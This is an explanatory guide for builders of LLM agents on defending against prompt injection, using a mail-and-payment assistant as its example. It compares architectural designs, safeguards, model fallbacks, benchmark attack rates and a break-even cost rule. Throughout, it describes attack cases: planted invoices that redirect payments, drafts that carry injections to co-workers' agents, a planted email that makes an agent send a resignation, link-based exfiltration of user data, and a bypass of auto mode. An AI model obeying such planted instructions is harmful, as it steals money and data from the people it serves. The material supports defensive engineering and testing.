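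Rashidi recommends cleaning the first tool result, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks occurred there. Cleaning only that result would be a poor way to save work in the mail assistant, because its reading step opens every message, including later ones. An agent whose job takes more than three calls will also reach later material more often.

### Designs that separate reading from acting

The simplest way to limit what a fooled model can do is to fix the format of the data passed between steps. OpenAI recommends outputs with required fields and fixed lists of values, because free text gives an attacker room to pass instructions to later steps. For example, the reading step might have to return a request type from a list of six, an amount and a date, which leave no room for an argument to ignore the payment limit. Adding a "summary" field that accepts any text would give the attacker that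 room again, and OpenAI warns that structure and isolation don't remove the risk completely.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

In one design, the agent writes its plan before it reads any outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan contains two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to email a fixed address. A calendar entry containing injected instructions can still change what the email says, but it can't add a third call or change the address.

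Another design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. The planner can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. For example, if a task requires an address from an email, the quarantined model extracts it and ordinary software stores it under a label such as "address A". The planner can then request a message to "address A" without seeing the address itself, and the software fills it in when the tool runs.

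The mail assistant described so far offers weaker protection than this because its planning step reads the reading step's notes. Limiting those notes to fixed fields helps, but the planner would have to work with labels alone to provide the same protection.

Even full separation does not stop every attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes the two-model design with computer-checked proofs and finds that it stops injected tool calls but not injected content in a value that the plan uses. For example, if the plan is to pay whatever account the invoice names, an attacker only has to put their own account number in the invoice. A model's ability to ignore injected instructions doesn't help here, because the invoice doesn't need to contain any.

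CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, addresses this by tracking where values come from. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes how the planner turns the user's request into a program in which each value carries a record of its origin and of who may receive it. Each tool has a policy that checks those records before the tool runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models a case in which the quarantined model extracts an address from an email. The address stays marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it, so a policy can block anything from being sent there. The protection depends on someone writing a correct policy for every tool.

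Girrens and Wang built a stricter system. Their planner runs once per request, before any tool runs, and a checker labels every value in the plan by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. A result is never more trustworthy than its least trustworthy input, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. The labels last from one request to the next. If the agent saves a malicious invoice on Monday and the user asks it on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday", the agent retrieves an account number that is still labeled untrusted.

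The checker also tracks the data that each decision depends on. If the plan is to pay when an email is an invoice, the email determines whether the payment happens, even if the amount and account come from the company's own records. A strict policy blocks that payment as well.

With these checks on, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office accounts, though the study reports results for only one kind of attack. But the share of user tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the checks rejected plans in which an action depended on outside information. A lot of office work involves such actions.

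Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more optimistic about email. They expect little loss of usefulness for most requests to an email assistant, because outside text should rarely determine which actions it takes. This holds for a request to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, but much less for a workflow that decides what to do with each incoming message. The builder of such a workflow has to write the branches in advance, for example to pay an invoice that matches an order and falls below the limit, and to ask a person about everything else.

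### When a cheap reading model is acceptable

A cheap reading model is acceptable when an attacker would gain little by fooling it. It should have no tools, return only fixed fields, and see no confidential material other than the message it is reading. The program that makes payments should take the account number from the company's records, not the email. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, a monitor that can check each request against a list of allowed payees and withdraw tools from an agent after it reads untrusted content. Under these conditions, the reading model can't send money to an unapproved payee even if it obeys every planted instruction.

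A compromised reader can also label an urgent contract notice as advertising, report the wrong due date, or inflate an amount that the builder has no order to check against. If it drafts replies, the attacker can influence what the company tells its customers and colleagues. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a draft could also carry a new injection to a co-worker's assistant. A stronger reader is worth considering where no later check would catch one of these errors.

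Handling each message in a separate call limits the damage further. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an isolated model checks each file and outputs only whether it contains an invoice. A hostile file can cause itself to be wrongly marked as an invoice, but it can't change the result for any other file. Putting twenty emails into one call to save tokens removes this protection, since one hostile email could then alter the notes on the other nineteen.

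Fixed fields make the workflow less flexible. A supplier's offer of a discount for paying half now and half in March doesn't fit into fields for amount and date, so a person has to read that email. The two-model design also keeps the text that most needs interpretation away from the better model. If the cheaper reader model misunderstands a complicated message, the planner can't correct the error because it doesn't receive the message.

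Human approval can cover some of the remaining risk. ChatGPT checks whether the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, and then either shows the user what would be sent or blocks it. Approval works less well when people have to give it constantly, or when the harmful part of a message isn't visible. Builders should also be careful about who can see the details of blocked requests. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who sees those details may learn private information from them, but that seeing only which tool the system blocked is harmless.

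### How the model at a step can change unnoticed

A builder's test results apply to the models that were tested, and the model at a step can change without anyone editing the workflow.

GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes an automatic routing setting that chooses a model based on the complexity of the request and which models are available. In June its options included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and GitHub says the list will change. The same request could therefore go to a different tier or developer on another day. A router that judges complexity may also send a short, simple-looking email to a small model, even though a short email can be hostile. Copilot shows which model produced each answer, but nobody would be checking this during an overnight workflow.

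Usage limits can have the same effect in chat products. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically switches subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 at medium effort when they reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro. Users who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 when it was released, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name kept it.

Safety blocks are another cause. In Anthropic's apps, a block switches the conversation from Fable to an Opus model and shows the user a notice. The Opus model then stays for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and content from connected services. An email that quotes exploit code could therefore trigger the switch, regardless of who sent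 it or what the user asked for.

Fable sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 does the same, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The cybersecurity fallback matters more here, because attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 far more often than Opus 5 in Anthropic's July tests.

On the API, fallback happens only if the builder sets it up. Without it, a blocked request returns a technically successful response that is marked as a refusal and may contain no text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that monitoring based on error rates will never detect these refusals. In the mail assistant, a harness that doesn't check for refusals might store an empty note, and the email would be left out of the morning's work.

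With fallback on, the API may send later turns of the conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour after a switch. Those turns contain no marker of a handover, though the response still names the model that produced it. Calls to sub-agents need their own fallback setting. Builders can list up to three fallback models themselves, which lets them choose ones they have tested.

Willison reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its policy was to make the model less effective, without telling the user, on some requests about developing advanced language models. After heavy criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible and have Opus 4.8 answer the flagged requests.

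OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the company also rerouted suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that request logs showed which model had answered. OpenAI's newer help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, mentions only delayed or withheld answers.

A software update can change the model behind a sub-agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sub-agent called Explore that searches and reads files, so it is often the first to read text planted in a project. Explore used to always run on Haiku. According to Anthropic's documentation, from version 2.1.198 it uses the main conversation's model, capped at Opus on Anthropic's API. If the main model is Fable, Explore therefore runs on Opus there but on Fable on some other platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock. A user can also set it back to Haiku to save money. Two teams with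 the same main model may therefore have different models reading their files.

A harness that logs the model's name on every response can detect most of these changes, but not a new version under an old name. OpenAI gave the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol the same name, and did the same with Luna. An employee who tested a suspicious email on the August version in ChatGPT would have learned little about how the company's Codex agent, still on the July version, would handle it. Shortened names are even less specific. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the name "gpt-5.6" leads to Sol in OpenAI's API, although the name doesn't indicate a tier. Builders can use the full model name and repeat their own attack tests on a schedule, even when nothing in the workflow appears to have changed.

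## When a risky workflow justifies a stronger model

OpenAI's guide for agent builders recommends GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini at each step, "especially for higher-risk workflows". OpenAI calls this a more resilient default and lists it alongside six other measures, including fixed output formats and human approval of tool calls. The guide doesn't define a higher-risk workflow or name the models these two improve on. Because the recommendation includes GPT-5-mini, a small model, OpenAI was probably telling builders to move off the previous generation, not up to a flagship. OpenAI now files the guide under "Legacy APIs".

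The evidence for replacing GPT-4o-mini with a newer model is stronger for GPT-5-mini than for GPT-5. In Wang's two-agent workflow, GPT-5-mini usually kept planted text out of its summary, while GPT-4o-mini never did. Nguyen and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 on INFUSE, a command-line benchmark. When a language model judged the runs, attack success rates were 33.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.3% for GPT-5. When programs checked for actual damage, the rates were nearly equal, at 27.1% and 25.8%.

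OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* gives much stricter advice. OpenClaw is open-source software for running a personal agent. Its owner uses it through chat apps and can connect it to email, files and a browser. OpenClaw's developers recommend a top-tier model from the newest generation for every bot with access to tools, files or networks. They also advise against smaller models for untrusted inboxes, and accept them only where the input is trusted and the assistant has no tools.

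They base this partly on Dziemian and colleagues' competition, in which attack success fell from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, and conclude that robustness tracked capability within a model family. Three models are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since one ran with a different reasoning setting. Other results don't fit that pattern. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5-Nano on INFUSE, and Sonnet 5 beat the more expensive Opus 5 in several of Anthropic's tests.

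Anthropic's newest small model also only partly fits the advice. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a computer through its screen. A mail assistant that fetches messages through an email tool would avoid that weakness. Haiku 5.5 also refused about 82.6% of malicious computer-use requests, up from 58.9% for Haiku 4.5 and higher than the rate for Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. So a risk of jailbreaks isn't automatically a reason to move up a tier.

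OpenClaw's developers also suggest having a separate agent without tools read untrusted content and pass a summary to the main agent. The summary is free text, so it could still carry injected instructions, which may be why they still want a strong model for inboxes. The case for a strong model would be weaker if the reader could only fill in fixed fields. The owner also has to restrict which agents the reader can message, because OpenClaw lets agents message one another by default and treats an empty list of permitted contacts as allowing every pair.

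### Private data, untrusted content and the power to act

Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. When an agent has all three, instructions in the untrusted content can make it fetch private data and send it to an attacker. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft, whichever model the agent runs on.

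Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person has to approve its actions, or the builder needs some other reliable check.

Meta's version of the third property is broader because it also covers actions that change something. If a false invoice gets the mail assistant to pay a criminal, the trifecta doesn't describe the attack, since no secret has left the company, but Meta's third property still applies. Meta's rule also has a gap, because two properties can be enough for serious harm. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files could wipe a shared folder without seeing anything confidential.

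A workflow can therefore be considered high-risk if it combines private data, untrusted content and the power to act or send information, either in a single agent or across steps that pass free text to one another. The mail assistant meets this definition as long as its reading step writes free-text notes.

Willison's list and Meta's Rule of Two make no exception for better models, so they apply to Claude Fable 5.2 as much as to Haiku 5.5. A builder should first see whether the workflow can do without one of the properties, and then consider whether a stronger model is worth its price for the remaining risk.

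### A break-even rule

Suppose n hostile inputs reach a workflow step in some period. Each succeeds with probability p₁ against the cheap model and p₂ against the stronger one, and a success costs the company L on average. If the stronger model adds C to the bill over the same period, it pays for itself when

n × (p₁ − p₂) × L > C.

At the list prices of early December 2026, moving the mail assistant's reading step from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Opus 5.5 would raise its cost from $1.25 to $50 a day. The planning step handles only 200 messages, so the same change would raise its cost only from $0.20 to $8 a day. Over 30 days, the extra cost would be about $1,460 for reading and $234 for planning.

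The attack success rates are from the Claude 4.5 generation, which has to serve as a proxy because both tiers faced comparable attacks in two published tests. These were Dziemian and colleagues' competition and a browser test in which Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts at each environment. The last two columns give the average loss per successful attack at which the upgrade breaks even, if one hostile email a month reaches the step.

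| Rates from | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Break-even loss, planning | Break-even loss, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.3% | 0.5% | $29,000 | $183,000 |
| Browser, no safeguards | 12.0% | 8.0% | $5,900 | $37,000 |
| Browser, improved safeguards | 2.4% | 1.4% | $23,000 | $146,000 |

The money is better spent on the planning step, where the same reduction in risk costs about a sixth as much as at the reading step. The gap widens when later steps are counted. Suppose a fooled planner leads to a payment half the time and a fooled reader one time in twenty. With the competition's rates, the payment at stake would have to be about $59,000 to justify a stronger model for planning and $3.7 million to justify one for reading.

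The number of hostile emails matters just as much. If one arrived every day instead of every month, the planner's figure would fall from $59,000 to about $2,000, the size of an ordinary invoice. A payment limit, by contrast, weakens the case for a stronger model. If the harness sends every payment above $1,000 to a person, a successful attack can't take enough to justify even the better planner at that daily rate, unless it leads to several payments.

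For attackers who keep trying, the calculation changes so that n counts attackers and each probability covers all of an attacker's attempts. Gray Swan's July attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 43.9% of cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the planner on GPT-6.2 Sol instead of GPT-6 Luna costs an extra $3.80 a day, or about $1,390 a year. If the gap between the newer models is as large as the gap between the older ones, and one determined attacker targets the workflow each year, GPT-6.2 Sol is worth the extra money when a successful attack would cost more than about $5,800.

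A more resistant model sometimes costs the same or less. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads and is more resistant to injection. Haiku 5.5's token prices are 90% below Haiku 4.5's for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and according to Pogorelec, Anthropic considers it the most resistant Haiku so far. Builders on an older release should consider these upgrades before paying for a higher tier, but they should check for regressions, such as Opus 5.5's weakness with pasted text, before switching.

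The more expensive model can also be the more vulnerable one. Then p₁ − p₂ is negative, and no potential loss is large enough to justify the higher price. Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 19.47% against Sonnet 5, both with thinking on. A coding team that expected such attacks would have no security reason to pay more for Opus 5.

### Why a benchmark rate is not a breach probability

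The break-even losses in the table differ by a factor of five depending on which test the rates come from, and none of those rates measures how often a real hostile email would succeed. Someone who sends the same message to thousands of companies knows far less about each target than the competition's attackers did, so most hostile emails should succeed less often.

Other differences make the real figure higher. The competition's rates mostly exclude harmful actions that the agent reported to its user, but a payment is a loss whether or not the agent reports it. Counting those actions widens the gap between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 from 0.8 percentage points to about one, so the break-even losses would be a fifth lower.

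The number of hostile inputs is harder to estimate than their success rate. A company can count the phishing emails its filter catches, but most of those target people, and it can't count injections that go unnoticed. A stronger model could reduce the number of attacks as well as their success rate, because criminals will send more if they learn that an agent obeys them.

An average also doesn't show how unevenly losses fall. A company might go three years without an incident and then lose $400,000 in one night because the same message worked on every mailbox. Under the rule, that is equivalent to losing about $11,000 a month, but a small firm might survive only the monthly losses. That firm has good reason to pay more than the break-even price, or to set a payment limit that makes the large loss impossible.

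The calculation is most useful when the result is far from break-even. A step that can at worst mislabel a newsletter doesn't justify a flagship model, even at the most pessimistic rates. But if a step can move six-figure sums and processes hostile mail every week, a stronger planner is easily worth the extra $8 or $16 a day, even if the benchmark overstates its advantage tenfold.

### A better model or more safeguards

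Builders can also add safeguards around their current model, such as Anthropic's probes and auto mode. The table shows the attack success rate per attempt with and without these safeguards. The first two rows are from Anthropic's July card for Opus 5, and the coding rows are from its September card for Fable 5.1.

| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, auto mode | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
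| Browser, auto mode | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Browser, improved safeguards | Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Browser, improved safeguards | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, probes | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, probes | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, probes | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

In the browser, safeguards reduced successful attacks far more than upgrading the model did. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than eight, but turning on auto mode for Opus 4.8 left one successful attack in 1,290 attempts. Haiku 4.5 with the improved safeguards was also much harder to hijack than Opus 4.5 without them.

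Safeguards vary a great deal in quality, though, so having them isn't enough. The first version in Anthropic's browser extension only lowered Haiku 4.5's rate from 12.0% to 11.1%. The May 2026 safeguards brought Opus 4.8's rate down to 0.5%, as VentureBeat reported, and by July the figure was 0.08%. Anthropic describes these protections as part of its own products, so they may not come with the model when a builder uses a custom harness.

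The coding results are less reassuring. With probes on, the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5. The probes stopped four fifths of the attacks that worked on Opus 5 but only a fifth of those that worked on Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's rate with probes was 15.76%, and it would have been about 4% if they had stopped four fifths of its attacks too. Perhaps the attacks that still work on Opus 5 are crude ones that probes can detect, while only subtler ones work on Sonnet 5. A builder therefore can't estimate how well a model and a safeguard will work together from the model's failure rate and the safeguard's average success rate.

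The same test provides the best evidence for paying for the top tier. In the stronger attack, Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and none of the injections in them worked. Every successful injection was in a request that the cybersecurity classifier had diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted requests may have been harder, so this doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have withstood all of them. But it suggests that a team paying for Fable should care a good deal about which model answers the diverted requests.

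Warnings in the prompt are the cheapest protection. Nguyen and colleagues tested five defences on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, which they chose because undefended agents did especially badly on them.

| Defence | Mean attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit warnings against injected instructions | 14.3% |
| Markers around outside text that show its source | 25.7% |
| Rewording outside text before the model reads it | 41.9% |
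| Qwen Guard, a separate safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier | 44.0% |

When given explicit warnings, the small Qwen3-4B followed only 1.4% of the attacks. If such a warning takes 200 tokens, adding it to the company's 10,000 daily messages costs $0.20 a day on Haiku 5.5, compared with almost $49 for moving the reading step to Opus 5.5. The two classifiers did poorly, probably because their developers built them to catch harmful chat messages, and a planted instruction in a file may not look harmful.

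The warnings affected ordinary work unevenly. With them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 percentage points more of its tasks under attack, presumably because the attacker's instructions no longer diverted it. GPT-4o-mini gained 8.6 points, but Gemma 3 12B lost 16.9. Rewording outside text made attacks slightly more successful against two of the models. The attacks were written before the warnings, and an attacker who knew of a warning could try to argue around it, so 14.3% is probably too optimistic for a determined attacker.

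OpenAI's guide stresses human approval more than any other safeguard, and tells builders to have users confirm every operation, even those that only read data. A study that Anthropic published and Willison discusses suggests that people are bad at reviewing such requests. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and partway through each session a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the usual permission requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but Willison finds it believable that people who have to click "OK" every few steps stop reading. The mail assistant should therefore ask a manager about three unusual payments a day rather than about every email it opens.

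### Whether a model can be a security boundary

A security boundary enforces a rule no matter what text an attacker supplies. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models enforce no such boundary between instructions and data, and that the flaw may never be fully fixable. It wants designers to limit what a model can do when it mistakes data for instructions. On this view, choosing a model by its attack success rate is a mistake, because a model that fails against one attack in 200 still doesn't enforce a boundary.

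Model developers broadly accept that prompt injection remains a risk. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, OpenAI compares injection to scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Anthropic has said that even a 1% attack success rate is a meaningful risk. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants broke all 13 models they attacked.

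Anthropic's staff have been more confident about auto mode, and one employee joked that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison reports that the company commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode on 72 scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, about 4% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code that got past auto mode 80% of the time with Opus 5. In a few runs, the model detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked its command.

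In Rehberger's attack, the agent ran a downloaded file that didn't do what it appeared to do. Strictly speaking, this wasn't a prompt injection, because the agent never obeyed a stranger's instruction. A model with perfect resistance to injected instructions could have made the same mistake. Rehberger and Willison both conclude that such agents should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts network access and contains no passwords or keys.

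Fixed rules can fail too. Claude's chat product lets the model open only certain web addresses, so that an attacker can't get it to send out private data inside an address. Ayush Paul found that the rule also allowed links on pages the model had already opened, and used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed that permission. This fix closes the route for every message an attacker might write, whereas training a model further only makes some messages less likely to work.

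The choice of model still matters, although the objection is right about what a model can guarantee. Some permissions can't be cut without making the agent useless. In OpenAI's post, a user asks the Atlas agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The agent needs to read the inbox and send mail to do this job. A confirmation step might catch the resignation, if the user reads it. Otherwise, how often such attacks succeed depends on how well the model resists them. At the competition's rates, 200 such emails would produce on average about one success against Opus 4.5 and about 17 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

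OpenClaw's developers take roughly this position. They call model choice the "first and cheapest layer" and want hard limits to prevent any damage the owner couldn't accept. Changing a model takes only one line of configuration, but a stronger model isn't the cheapest layer to run. For a new workflow, it also seems better to set the limits first. Limits on payments and recipients cost almost nothing per message and work with every model, and once they are in place, a stronger model may have little left to prevent.

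### Testing the actual workflow

Published rates can narrow the choice to two or three models. To choose between them, a builder has to test the exact model versions on tasks like the company's own, in the harness that will run them and with the real tools, instructions and safeguards. Each of these can change the result. Nguyen and colleagues found that the harness did when they replayed their attacks in commercial coding agents.

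For the mail assistant, this means running copies of ordinary mail through the whole workflow, with and without planted instructions, on test accounts that can't pay anyone. The attacks should include both false facts and commands, and some should arrive in text that employees paste into the chat. The builder should record any unwanted payment or message the assistant attempted, whether it alerted anyone, and how many genuine requests it completed. Logging which model answered also helps, so that results from a fallback model aren't confused with those from the model being tested.

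Small tests can't detect the differences in the break-even table. Distinguishing a 1.3% failure rate from a 0.5% one with reasonable confidence takes about 2,200 independent attempts on each model. If each attempt is the size of a single planning call, testing both Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 would cost around $90 in total, which is less than the extra cost of running the planner on Opus for two weeks. Writing enough varied attacks costs more, since 2,200 copies of one message amount to little more than one attempt. Nguyen and colleagues have published their benchmark's code, which builders can use as a starting point.

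A company that can test each model with only 300 varied attacks will still find out whether one of them fails often. If neither fails at all, each model's true failure rate could be as high as 1%, and the company can reasonably choose the one that does the ordinary work better for the money.
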